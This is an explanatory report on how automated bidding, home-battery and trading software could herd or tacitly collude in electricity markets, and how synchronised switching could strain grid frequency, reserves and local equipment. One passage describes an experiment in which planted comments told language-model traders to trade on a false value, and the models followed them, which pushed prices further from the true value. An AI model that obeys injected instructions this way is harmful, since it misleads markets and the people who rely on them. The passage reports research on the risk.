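# Herding and Tacit Collusion among AI Systems in Power Grids

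## What are herding and tacit collusion on a power grid?

Power companies and households increasingly let software decide when to buy, sell, store or use electricity. When many such programs act on the same grid, they can herd or tacitly collude. In herding, programs copy one another or follow price movements that others caused, so a small disturbance becomes a large one. In tacit collusion, rival sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to punish undercutting. Economists knew of both patterns long before computers traded electricity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, argues that herding and tacit collusion would make each other worse on a grid run by many AI agents.

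### Supply, demand and frequency

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations, batteries and imports must together supply as much power as consumers draw at every moment. Batteries can shift energy from one hour to another, but they are still part of this balance, since a battery counts as a consumer while it charges and as a supplier while it discharges.

Operators can tell whether supply matches demand from the grid's frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles. The standard rate is 50 times a second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. Many generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with the current. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, so the machines slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Small deviations happen all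 day, but a large one can damage equipment, so protective devices disconnect power stations or consumers before that happens. Losing a power station while the frequency is already low deepens the shortage.

To prevent this, the grid operator keeps reserve, which is capacity held ready to correct a sudden imbalance. The fastest reserve responds automatically within seconds. Slower reserve takes over after some minutes and frees the fast reserve for the next disturbance. Operators size their reserve mainly for failures they can list in advance, such as the loss of the largest power station, rather than for many small devices acting at the same time.

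### The markets

In most of Europe, companies trade the same electricity several times before anyone uses it. The day-ahead market is an auction for each period of the following day. Those periods have become shorter. A regulatory decision in September 2024 opened the joint European auction to 15-minute products, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's transmission operators. Traders have used 15-minute contracts since October 2025, according to Vattenfall's *What is intraday trading?*

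After the auction, the weather forecast may change or a plant may break down. Companies then correct their positions on the intraday market, where they trade on the day of delivery. The volumes are large. The power exchange EPEX SPOT (2025) reported 19,502 gigawatt-hours of intraday trades for July 2025, about 7% more than a year earlier. The grid operator closes any gap between supply and demand that remains at delivery by calling on reserves in the balancing market. Companies that deviated from their declared schedules then pay or receive the imbalance price.

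Australia's National Electricity Market clears every five minutes and has no day-ahead auction. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) describes how a battery's operator there submits a bid stack, a list of the quantities offered in ten successively higher price bands, and can revise it until shortly before delivery.

Both the European day-ahead auction and the Australian market pay a uniform price. In an invented example, consumers need 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour, and five sellers make offers.

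| Seller | Quantity offered | Price asked per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 50 MW | €0 |
| Hydro plant | 30 MW | €20 |
| Battery A | 20 MW | €60 |
| Battery B | 20 MW | €60 |
| Gas plant | 50 MW | €150 |

The auctioneer accepts offers in order of price, starting with the cheapest. Wind and hydro cover 80 MW, and the two batteries share the remaining 20 MW. The most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everybody, so all sellers receive €60 and consumers pay €6,000. The wind farm collects €3,000, although it offered its power at €0.

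The advantage of this design is that a small seller can offer at cost, because its offer determines whether it sells but hardly ever what it earns per unit. The weakness is that whoever controls the offers near the margin, the point where supply meets demand, can move the price of every megawatt-hour in the auction, including those that other companies sell. In the evening, when solar output has gone and demand is high, these offers often come from batteries.

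### The software now in use

This report discusses four kinds of program. An autobidder calculates and submits market bids for a battery or generator with little human intervention. Virtual power plant software operates many small devices, such as home batteries, and trades their power as if they were one plant. A home energy management system runs a single household's solar panels, battery and car charger. An intraday trading program buys and sells contracts on the exchanges, sometimes for a firm that owns no power station and serves no customers.

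Automated trading's share of the market is fairly well known. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin from the EU agency that watches wholesale energy markets for abuse, cites Financial Times figures that put the automated share of volume on the EPEX exchange at 44% in 2020 and 70% in 2024. Slides from EPEX SPOT (2024) give 68% of volume and 86% of trades for 2024. These figures count orders that reach the exchange through a machine interface, regardless of how the program arrived at them. EU law doesn't distinguish between methods either. It defines algorithmic trading as the use of any program that sets the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. The official register is not a reliable count of algorithmic traders. Only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants have declared that they trade by algorithm, which ACER contrasts with the extensive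 use its analysts see.

But both risks depend a good deal on how the program works. A fixed rule does what a person wrote down, for example "sell above €100". An optimiser calculates the most profitable schedule each time from forecast prices, the energy in the battery and the wear on its cells. A learning system adjusts itself from data. It may learn to forecast prices and pass the forecast to a rule or an optimiser, or it may learn how to bid by trial and error, from the profits its own bids earn. Learning to bid this way is called reinforcement learning, and only a program of this type could discover by itself that competing less aggressively with a rival is more profitable.

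Fixed rules are still common. In 2024, the Dutch competition and energy regulator, ACM, surveyed and interviewed energy traders and found that most of their algorithms were rule-based, with parameters the traders set themselves, while self-learning algorithms were arriving slowly. That finding is now two years old, and ACM's 2025 review of traders' documents did not update it. The review's findings, from December 2025, concerned risk controls, which varied widely between firms. Bonner (2026), in *'Set it and forget it'*, reports a claim by the software firm Gridmatic that grid battery operators in California lose millions by bidding with static strategies. Gridmatic sells the alternative, so the size of the loss deserves some caution, but it is easier to believe that operators still use static bidding.

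Households write rules too. newmoney's *Πώς ένα σπίτι μπορεί να κερδίζει χρήματα πουλώντας ηλεκτρική ενέργεια*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Andrew Austin, a Shropshire homeowner with an unusually large 200 kilowatt-hour battery. He programmed a computer to follow half-hourly tariffs and choose when to charge the battery and when to sell electricity. On 24 June, a hot day, the system sold electricity from 4 to 9 p.m. and earned him about £60.

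Commercial battery software mostly belongs among the optimisers. Eschenbaum describes how owners of Australian autobidders set goals and constraints, such as an appetite for risk, and the software calculates and submits the optimised bid stack. He thinks owners probably rarely override the result because the bidding is so fast and complicated. Similar services are spreading in Europe. The Austrian company enspired is to run a 202 MW battery in Romania with a platform that determines when to buy, sell or hold back energy for other services, according to StartupCafe's *Bateriile devin o afacere software*. The companies advertise the platform as artificial intelligence, which could mean anything from a forecast to a learned bidding policy.

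The same vagueness applies to home systems. The German firm 1KOMMA5° trades on the wholesale market for households through a program it calls Heartbeat AI. pv magazine Australia's *1KOMMA5° home energy ecosystem optimised with new AI platform* (2026) repeats the company's figures of 60,000 systems in Europe with a combined 600 MW of flexible capacity, and more than 4.8 million trading decisions a day. If those decisions all come from the 60,000 systems, each household accounts for about 80 a day, or one every 18 minutes. That rate looks more like rescheduling a battery for each new quarter-hour than high-speed speculation.

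Machine learning is used in intraday trading. Dünya's *Elektrik ticareti algoritmalara geçiyor* reports that BD Energy, a Danish firm that Octopus Energy has bought, uses learning and forecasting models in 15 countries, while people develop the algorithms, set the risk limits and handle unusual markets. The consultancy BCG says most of the value of AI in power trading comes from prediction, optimisation, automation and risk analysis. Both accounts suggest that learned forecasts feed other software, and neither documents a live program that learns how to bid through reinforcement learning.

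Evidence of language-model agents in live electricity trading is even thinner. The nearest candidate is SigenAgent, which the equipment maker Sigenergy launched in May 2026. Willis (2026), in *Global debut*, presents it as the company's move into agentic AI. According to Solarserver's *KI-Agent von Sigenergy konfiguriert Photovoltaik-Anlagen und Batteriespeicher* (2026), SigenAgent controls home solar panels and batteries, has a "Power Trader" component for real-time markets and virtual power plants, and is available through WhatsApp or Telegram. It needs users' express consent before it changes critical settings. The chat interface suggests a language model somewhere in the product, but the description does not identify one or indicate that one chooses the trades. So there is no documented case among these systems, although trading firms have little reason to publish what they run.

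### Correlated, synchronised, herding

Suppose a thousand home batteries discharge at 6 p.m. because the evening price is high. This is correlated action, which means many systems do the same thing for any reason, such as a common signal or common software. Correlated action need not be herding. Here, each battery would have discharged even without the other 999, because the tariff alone was reason enough. The result is mostly welcome, since a high price is a sign of scarcity and the batteries relieve it.

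Herding requires some systems to act because others did. Suppose the thousand batteries are now large enough to move the price. At 5.40 p.m. fifty of them start selling because of a faulty forecast, and the intraday price slips. The other 950 follow a rule to sell whenever the price has been falling for ten minutes, so they sell too, and the price drops further. An observer would see a thousand batteries discharging in the early evening, much as before, but the 950 would have waited if the first fifty had not sold.

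When a battery sells because the price is high, it lowers the price and gives the next battery less reason to sell. But when programs sell because the price is falling, each sale lowers the price further and gives the others more reason to sell.

The border is less clear in market data than in the example. Every price reflects other people's trades, so showing that a program reacted to a price is not enough. One has to know the rule it followed or estimate what it would have done if the others had not traded. Darius and colleagues define herding as self-reinforcing imitation, which fits the stricter usage, and illustrate it with a loop in which a news signal leads to automated buying, then trend-following, then media coverage.

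Synchronised action is correlated action that happens within the same seconds or minutes. If the thousand home batteries start at scattered moments between 5.30 and 6.30 p.m., the grid operator sees a gradual change in power, but if timers start them all at exactly 6 p.m., the operator sees a sudden step. At 5 kilowatts per battery, the step is 5 MW, which nobody would notice. With a million batteries it would be 5,000 MW, as much as several large power stations, even though no battery had copied another.

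### Tacit collusion and what resembles it

The two batteries in the auction also illustrate tacit collusion. Suppose the true cost of discharging is €60, including the forgone value of selling the stored energy at another hour. On a single evening, competition keeps the price at €60. If A asked €140, B could ask €139 and sell its full 20 MW, and A would sell nothing.

But the two compete every evening. If both ask €140, each sells 10 MW and earns 10 × (140 − 60) = €800, while consumers pay €14,000 instead of €6,000. B could undercut A by asking €139 and earn 20 × (139 − 60) = €1,580 that evening. But if A then returned to €60 for good, B would earn nothing from the next evening on. Two evenings at €140 would earn B €1,600, already more than the one-off gain from undercutting. Both therefore have a reason to keep asking €140, even though they have not communicated. This works only if the rivals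 compete repeatedly, can notice undercutting, and care enough about later profits.

In an explicit cartel, the managers of A and B would agree on €140, and consumers would pay the same as under tacit collusion. Competition law in the European Union and the United States forbids such an agreement, and investigators can look for evidence of it in letters and messages. Tacit collusion leaves no such evidence, and neither legal system generally punishes parallel high prices alone.

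Market power is a firm's ability to raise the price on its own. Imagine a colder evening on which consumers need 115 MW. Wind, hydro and battery B can supply 100. The auction must take the other 15 from A or from the gas plant at €150, so A can ask €149 and get it, for a profit of 15 × 89 = €1,335. The high price doesn't depend on B holding back or on any threat of punishment. Economists call this economic withholding, because A prices some of its capacity too high for the market to use all of it. Not offering the capacity would be physical withholding.

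A high price therefore does not prove collusion. ACM describes algorithmic collusion as the possibility that algorithms lead to a higher average price than there would be without them, and adds that this may count as tacit collusion. A higher average price is a reasonable warning sign but too broad a test, because a program that merely found the €149 offer on cold evenings would also raise the average.

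Hub-and-spoke coordination works through a third party, usually a supplier (the hub) that serves several competitors (the spokes) and passes common pricing rules or sensitive information between them. On a power grid, the hub could be the company whose autobidder computes the bids of both A and B. Two products already run two-thirds of the Australian battery capacity whose software provider is known.

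A shared supplier does not by itself amount to coordination. Two batteries with the same software may bid alike because the software makes the same estimate of scarcity for both, which is correlated action again. What matters is whether A's bid takes account of B's profit. Eschenbaum expresses this with a conduct parameter, written λ. In the two-battery example, A's bid would maximise

profit of A + λ × profit of B,

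where λ = 0 means independent bidding and λ = 1 means joint profit maximisation. Start from the evening on which both ask €140. With λ = 0, undercutting is attractive on that evening, since it lifts A's profit from €800 to €1,580. With λ = 1 the software counts B's loss as well, the total falls from €1,600 to €1,580, and it leaves the price where it is. It needs no threat and no second evening. If one company owned both batteries, anybody would expect a λ of 1, and a competition authority would count one seller. When separate owners share a provider, the ownership records still show two.

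Darius and colleagues treat these cases as one. They describe tacit collusion as arising through a hub-and-spoke arrangement, citing the US litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. But the four steps they then set out, in which one program raises its price and a rival's program observes this and follows, need no hub. It is better to separate the two cases because they call for different evidence. Evidence of collusion without a hub lies in how rivals react to each other, while hub-and-spoke collusion has to be identified from what a supplier's software maximises and whose data it uses.

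### The claim that each makes the other worse

Darius and colleagues argue that tacit collusion operates as a loop within the phase of herding when programs follow a rising price. In their view, herding and collusion then reinforce each other and make the market more volatile and fragile. Their argument assumes a hypothetical future smart grid with AI agents at every level, from household appliances to cross-border lines. They support the link between herding and collusion with a diagram and separate studies of each, but not with a simulation or market data in which the two occur together.

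## How do separate automated systems come to act together?

Batteries can charge and discharge in step without communicating. They may be responding to the same price or forecast, or running the same software, which is correlated action but not herding. Herding begins when they copy one another's trades, or respond to a price that their responses then change. In all four cases, the grid operator sees a swing in the batteries' combined charging or discharging.

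### How correlation adds up

Suppose 100,000 households each own a 5-kilowatt (kW) battery that at any moment is either discharging at full power or idle, with equal chance. Together they deliver 250 MW on average. The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from that average. For a single battery it is 2.5 kW, because its output is always 2.5 kW above or below its own average. For N batteries, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

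N · s² · (1 + (N − 1) · r),

where s is the standard deviation of one battery and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, the state of one battery gives no hint about another's. If r is 1, they always switch together.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 MW |
| 0.01 | 25 MW |
| 0.1 | 79 MW |
| 1 | 250 MW |

If the batteries were uncorrelated, their chance deviations would almost cancel, and the operator could treat the fleet as a steady 250 MW. A correlation of 0.1 between batteries makes the typical swing a hundred times larger. Nobody would notice this correlation by comparing two houses, because their batteries would be in the same state 55% of the time instead of 50%.

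Adding more batteries does not average out the problem. Doubling their number raises the standard deviation by 41% at r = 0, but doubles it at r = 0.1. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for trading programs. As the number of programs grows, the independent part of their errors cancels out and the correlated part remains.

The formula simplifies by using one correlation, r, for every pair of batteries at all times. On a real grid, r may be close to 0 on a quiet afternoon and close to 1 when the price spikes, so a yearly average would understate r in the worst hour. The formula also omits speed, so it does not distinguish a gradual swing from a synchronised one.

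### A common signal

The simplest source of correlation is a price that everybody sees, such as a household tariff.

Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated the effect of such a price on a million consumers who can choose when to run a washing machine or a heater. In each time step, a consumer buys one unit of electricity if the price is at or below a personal limit. After a purchase, the limit drops to a random lower value, because the washing is done. If the consumer doesn't buy, the limit typically has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rising to a random higher value, because the need has grown. The consumers don't learn or observe one another.

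On average, 979 of the million consumers bought in a given step. But when the price dipped, demand rose to more than a hundred times that level, so about one consumer in ten bought at the same moment. Prices fell below half the average in only 0.14% of the steps, but 16% of all purchases happened in those steps. The consumers benefited, paying 0.65 per unit when the average price was 1. Krause and colleagues found similar peaks with several other price series, including one based on a century of daily values of the Dow Jones share index.

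The hundredfold peaks need careful interpretation because the model covers only flexible demand, not lights, cookers and everything else that runs at fixed times. Each consumer buys about once in a thousand steps, so the average is very small and multiples of it look large. Krause and colleagues also set the prices in advance, so a rush of buyers never makes electricity more expensive. That would be a serious flaw in a model of an exchange, but it fairly describes a household tariff that the supplier fixed the day before.

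A shared forecast can lead separate programs to act together, just as a shared price can. If many programs use the same weather service and it overestimates tomorrow's sunshine, they will all sell more solar power than they can deliver, and then all try to buy power to cover the shortfall on the same afternoon.

### Common software and settings

Two programs can receive the same price and still respond differently because their owners have set different limits or their forecasts don't match. Shared software removes some of those differences. If a manufacturer ships its car chargers with a default start time of midnight and few owners change it, most of the chargers will start together whatever the tariff.

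Home batteries are more likely to charge at the same time when the software runs separately in each home than when one operator schedules the whole fleet. An operator scheduling 60,000 batteries knows their total demand and can spread their charging over the night. When 60,000 copies of the software run separately, each solves almost the same problem and arrives at almost the same answer without accounting for the total. Eschenbaum's Australian data show how closely the bids of commercial batteries move together when they use the same software.

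Buying software from different firms may also offer less protection than buyers expect, because the products may behave alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 invented market situations and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. After removing the part of each decision that could be explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, they found that the remainders were correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, seven models yield only 21 pairs, and many of them share a model, so the finding about companies is weak.

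Correlation can be useful when the shared view is correct. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues let language models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language models took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers then added eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the models to trade on a lower figure. With these comments, the pricing error grew with the share of language models and reached five to seven times the baseline. Part of this effect comes from models following an instruction, and there were only three runs per condition. Still, the same similarity that had improved the price made it worse once the shared information was false. A shared wind forecast could likewise help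 when it is accurate and do harm when it is wrong.

Group size can also matter. In a news release from City St George's, University of London, Quadir describes a study in which pairs of language-model agents each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. The researchers varied the group size from two agents to a million. Larger groups became more predictable, until they settled on the same word practically every time. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In one case, groups of six or more settled on the word that the agents individually liked less.

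Battery owners have the opposite incentive, because each earns less when the others sell at the same time. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to electricity, but it is a reason to doubt that a test with ten devices will predict what ten thousand will do.

### Imitation and momentum

Copying others can be sensible. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper (Hansen and Lee, 2025), uses a classic experiment that shows when. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chance. Traders act one after another, and each sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

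Assume that the price stays at 50. The first two traders buy, so both must have received good hints. The third receives a bad hint, which cancels one of the good ones and leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. Its expected value is therefore 70, so the third trader buys at 50 despite the bad hint. The fourth learns nothing from this purchase and is in the same position as the third. From here on everybody buys, and no more private information reaches the market. Economists call this an information cascade. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two traders both receive misleading hints and start a cascade in the wrong direction.

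If the price instead responds to trades, it stands at about 84 after two purchases. The third trader still values the asset at 70 and therefore sells, so no cascade forms. Traders have no reason to imitate each other when the price fully reflects each trade. Imitation can still be profitable for a while if the traders know something the price-setter does not, because the price then adjusts too slowly.

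Prices on a power exchange do respond to trades, so copying others for their information should be less attractive there than in a market with a fixed price. The herding loop that Darius and colleagues describe relies on something cruder, namely programs that trade on the price movement itself. It has four steps:

1. A small piece of news, such as a favourable forecast for renewable generation, produces a positive signal in programs that scan text for market sentiment.
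2. These programs buy automatically, and the price rises slightly.
3. Other programs and human traders who follow price trends notice the rise and buy too, which pushes the price up further.
4. Trade media and analysis platforms report the rise. Their reports strengthen the original signal and bring in more buyers.

The loop ends when an outside shock arrives or when enough traders take their profits, and the price may then fall abruptly.

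The example in the first step is odd for electricity, because a forecast of plentiful wind normally lowers the price, so a well-informed program would sell. The argument still holds because the loop works just as well when prices fall. The fourth step is harder to accept for short-term trading. A speculator can hold a share or a barrel of oil for months while the story spreads, but an intraday electricity contract ends in delivery within hours. By then, a trader with no power station and no customers must have closed the position or pay the imbalance price. Media coverage could plausibly feed a trend in contracts for next month or next year, but for tonight's power the loop would have to run on the second and third steps.

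Darius and colleagues also take their supporting evidence from elsewhere. They cite a study by Chang and others, who found that participants in energy markets followed each other more during extreme swings in the oil price and during crises such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. Their evidence for the sudden collapse is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They don't expect mature trading agents to follow prices blindly forever, but argue that a short phase of imitation among some agents could be enough to do harm. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one the diagram of a self-reinforcing loop suggests. The imitation doesn't require learning either, since a fixed trend-following rule would produce it.

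### Delayed feedback

Delays can make a market unstable even if there are no trend-followers and everybody responds sensibly to prices, using less electricity when it is expensive and more when it is cheap.

Suppose each extra megawatt of demand raises the price by *a* euros, and each one-euro increase cuts demand by *b* megawatts one interval later. An extra 100 MW of demand raises the price by 100*a* euros, so consumers cut demand by 100*ab* MW in the next interval. That lowers the price, and they use more in the following interval. Each round multiplies the disturbance by −*ab*.

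For example, let *a* be €0.10. If *b* is 5 MW per euro, *ab* is 0.5. If *b* is 15, *ab* is 1.5.

| Interval | Disturbance with *ab* = 0.5 | Disturbance with *ab* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 MW | +100 MW |
| 1 | −50 MW | −150 MW |
| 2 | +25 MW | +225 MW |
| 3 | −12.5 MW | −338 MW |
| 4 | +6 MW | +506 MW |

With five-minute intervals, the first market has almost settled after twenty minutes, while the disturbance in the second has grown to five times its original size. The households in the two markets may be identical, because *b* is the combined response of all devices. For example, 30,000 batteries could give a *b* of 5, and 90,000 batteries of the same type could give a *b* of 15. A market can therefore become unstable as more batteries are added, even if no individual program changes.

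Without the delay, the more responsive market would instead be the steadier one. If consumers submitted their willingness to pay in the auction itself, the auction would set the price and their response together. The extra 100 MW would then shrink at once to 100/(1 + *ab*), which is 67 MW in the first market and 40 MW in the second.

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) develops a more general version. In its model, the grid operator knows what the generators charge but not what consumers are willing to pay. In the basic case, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of meeting it. Consumers, who optimise but do not learn, then choose the amount that suits them best at that price. The model assumes that power lines and generators never reach their limits, that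 reserve is always sufficient and that generation is fully predictable.

The outcome depends on how strongly demand reacts to the price compared with how strongly supply does. Economists measure each reaction as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% price rise cuts demand by 0.4% and raises supply by 0.8%, the ratio of demand's reaction to supply's is 0.5. Near the point where supply equals demand, this ratio is the *ab* of the simple example. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the ratio stays below 1 at every price, and that its volatility cannot exceed a constant divided by (1 − the highest ratio). This ceiling is five times higher when the highest ratio is 0.9 than when it is 0.5, and it grows without bound as the highest ratio approaches 1.

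Their summary adds that the market eventually becomes unstable when the ratio is above 1, but this is not always true. In one of their examples, the highest ratio is 2 and the market is still stable, because part of the demand does not respond to price and the ratio comes near 2 only when electricity is almost free. Stability depends on the ratio at prices that actually occur in the market.

Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated a day with a new price every five minutes and an average demand of about 4,000 MW. In a market where nearly all demand responded to the price, which they call practically unstable, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another, where a large part of demand ignored the price, volatility was 2.3 times as high. The two markets also had different generation costs, so the share of responsive consumers does not explain the whole gap. But when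 a third set of simulations varied that share and kept costs the same, volatility rose as the share did. The researchers conclude that real-time pricing for a small part of the population would do little harm.

Better forecasting by the operator had limited benefit. When the operator predicted demand from several past intervals, the simulated market could recover from small disturbances at ratios up to roughly 3, but it could not recover from every disturbance once the ratio exceeded about 1.05.

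Krause and colleagues present their result as a correction to models with a single average consumer, which they say predict that flexible prices will smooth demand. Their own model has a million different consumers, but its price never reacts to them. Roozbehani and colleagues do use an average consumer, and their market can still amplify fluctuations because the price reacts to demand but arrives late. Their model leaves out any differences between consumers that matter. A real fleet has both varied consumers and a reacting price, so its demand could fluctuate more or less than in either model. The oscillations in the Dutch balancing market are a real case to compare with the two models.

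### What pulls systems apart

Batteries differ in how much charge they hold at any moment. An empty battery can't sell at any price and a full one can't charge, so a common signal moves only part of the fleet. If states of charge vary at random, they considerably lower the correlation between the batteries' actions. But they often vary together. A sunny day fills most home batteries in a region by the afternoon, and a night of low prices fills the rest. Even when devices differ, they can still act together. The consumers in the model by Krause and colleagues all had their own changing limits, and the peaks still occurred.

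Saturation is a stronger limit. A 5 kW battery that holds 10 kWh is empty after two hours of full discharge. Krause and colleagues found that several low prices in a row led to progressively smaller purchases, because the consumers who wanted to buy had already done so. Saturation also limits delayed feedback. A fleet of 100,000 such batteries can add at most 500 MW by moving from idle to full discharge, so the swings in the table would soon stop growing. However, saturation also contributes to the next peak, because more consumers are waiting for the price to drop the longer it stays high.

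A system that learns from its profits could go further and shift its sales to a less crowded hour, because selling when everybody else sells earns less. This would spread the batteries out if the programs experimented at different times and settled on different hours. If they are copies of one algorithm that learn from the same public prices, they may all move to the same hour. Some randomness in each program's choice, such as a random delay before it starts, would make this less likely.

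Language models might also be less inclined to herd than people. Hansen and Lee ran the experiment with private hints on four language models and compared their decisions with those of 32 finance professionals from an earlier study in London. When the price fully absorbed each trade, the models followed their own hints in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. When the price moved more slowly, the figures were 97% and 51%. Cascades made up between 0 and 9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and the models' cascades went against the crowd.

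The models herded little because they often ignored what earlier trades revealed. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own hint alone. This lowered their earnings in the slow-moving market, where following the crowd would have been the best choice in more than a third of cases. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions in that market, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The low rate of herding therefore applies to models without such guidance, and trading firms could remove it by tuning their models for profit.

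Changing the colours of the hints also had a large effect. Hansen and Lee used red for the good hint and green for the bad one, against the usual convention, and explained this in the instructions. A quarter of all decisions were then plain errors, all made by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which bought on every bad hint and sold on every good one. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. If a whole fleet had run on the older model, its agents would all have misread the hints in the same way without imitating one another. Hansen and Lee deliberately exclude the effects of shared models, so their comparison with people offers little evidence about common software.

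Other tests suggest more imitation. *Fin-Bias* (2026) measured how often language models agreed with stock analysts after reading a company report. When the report included the analyst's rating, agreement rose in nearly all categories and averaged over 90% for many models. However, the proprietary models already agreed in roughly 85 to 90% of cases without seeing the rating. Only the increase can count as following the analyst, so most of the agreement classed as herding in the benchmark needs no imitation.

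All these experiments concern financial decisions rather than electricity trades, and their test of herding is whether it is rational for the individual trader. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this is the wrong test for systemic risk, because profitable and unprofitable herding both make extreme losses more likely. The same holds for electricity, where a sudden swing of 500 MW needs the same amount of reserve whether or not the batteries' owners profited from it.

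## When does synchronised action endanger the electricity supply?

Darius and colleagues assert that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven smart grid can cause a widespread blackout. To do that, a software mistake has to make many physical devices switch within seconds or minutes of each other, and the combined change in power has to exceed what the reserve can correct or the local wires can carry.

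### How fast the frequency moves

Suppose a large fleet of batteries stops discharging all at once. The grid's rotating machines slow down, and at first the frequency falls at the rate

f · P / (2 · E),

where f is the nominal frequency, P is the imbalance in megawatts and E is the rotational energy in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). The 2 is there because energy of motion grows with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy loses only about 0.5% of its speed.

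The machines on a 50 Hz grid serving an island the size of Great Britain could plausibly hold 120,000 MW·s of kinetic energy. A shortage of 500 MW drains 500 MW·s in the first second, or 0.42% of the total. The machines slow by half that percentage, so the frequency falls by about 0.10 Hz.

| Imbalance | Initial change in frequency | Time from 50 to 49 Hz if nothing responded |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 0.10 Hz per second | 9.5 seconds |
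| 1,000 MW | 0.21 Hz per second | 4.8 seconds |
| 3,000 MW | 0.63 Hz per second | 1.6 seconds |

The 100,000 home batteries in the earlier calculation would cause the first imbalance by going from full discharge to idle, and the second by going from full discharge to full charge. If they switched the other way, the frequency would rise as fast as it would fall in these cases.

In continental Europe, automatic load shedding starts at 49 Hz. Relays then disconnect parts of the local networks, and all their customers, to bring demand down to supply. The last column of the table is a worst case, because reserve starts to respond within seconds and many motors draw less power as they slow down. But it shows why the fastest reserve has to act automatically.

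### What the reserve can absorb

EU rules require the grid operators of continental Europe to jointly hold about 3,000 MW of their fastest automatic reserve, roughly enough to cover the loss of two large nuclear reactors. This reserve must be fully active within 30 seconds. The continental grid also has far more rotating mass than an island grid. With ten times the kinetic energy in the table, a 3,000 MW shortage would lower the frequency by about 0.06 Hz in the first second, and the reserve would have time to act.

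This reserve would be used up if 600,000 home batteries, each discharging at 5 kW, all stopped within a few seconds, or if 300,000 switched straight to charging at the same rate. The 60,000 European systems of 1KOMMA5° have 600 MW of flexible capacity, a fifth of the reserve. A single supplier of that size therefore could not exhaust the reserve by switching its fleet off, but several suppliers following the same price might.

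The real margin is often smaller, because the same reserve also has to cover every other disturbance. A step of 1,000 MW that is harmless on a quiet afternoon is much riskier just after a power station has failed, or when companies have already misjudged their schedules, as happened in Germany in June 2019.

The danger depends on how fast demand changes as well as by how much. If 2,000 MW of demand appears within one second, only the automatic reserve and the rotating machines can respond. If the same demand builds up over half an hour, at about 67 MW a minute, ordinary power stations can follow it.

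Too little response to prices can also strain balancing reserves. ENTSO-E (2025), in a paper on flexibility from renewable energy, describes hours in which wind and solar output far exceeds demand. If plants keep producing even at extremely negative prices because their operators have no incentive to stop, the surplus can push these reserves to the limit. Batteries that charge at such prices relieve the grid, even when they all charge together, unless they start so abruptly or in such numbers that the surplus becomes a shortage.

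### Overloads and voltage

Local equipment can fail even when supply and demand match across the country. Suppose a street transformer can carry 400 kW and 40 of the homes it serves have an 11 kW car charger. If ten cars charge at a time, they draw 110 kW, which leaves 290 kW for everything else. If a cheap tariff starts all 40 chargers at midnight, they draw 440 kW, and the transformer overheats or a fuse disconnects the street. The national frequency barely changes. More reserve wouldn't help, because its power would have to pass through the same transformer.

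Voltage is also local. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains voltage through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors twice in every cycle and does no useful work. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A transmission line does both. It absorbs more reactive power than it supplies when it carries a large current, but when it carries little current it supplies more than it absorbs and the voltage rises.

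Reactive power doesn't travel well. The amount that flows along a line is roughly

V · (V₁ − V₂) / X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the sending and receiving ends, V is the voltage at the receiving end and X is a property of the line that grows with its length. Sending reactive power a long way would therefore require a large difference in voltage between the two ends, which the grid's limits do not allow. Operators need equipment near the problem, such as a power station that can adjust its reactive power or a reactor, a large coil they can switch on to lower the voltage.

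Devices can disturb the voltage without disturbing the frequency. If 1,000 MW of solar power in the south switches off just as 1,000 MW of gas-fired power in the north switches on, supply still equals demand and the frequency stays steady. But the lines that carried the solar power north are now lightly loaded, so the voltage in the south rises.

A single plant can endanger the supply on a weaker network. *Large moderately rapid voltage fluctuations due to a PV farm* (2026) describes a solar farm whose output swings as clouds pass. The transformer that corrects the voltage takes several minutes to adjust, so the voltage left its permitted range before the correction took effect. The paper concludes that wind and battery farms disturb their neighbours in the same way. A battery that follows five-minute prices could well change its output more abruptly than a solar farm does when a cloud passes.

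### Equipment with the same settings

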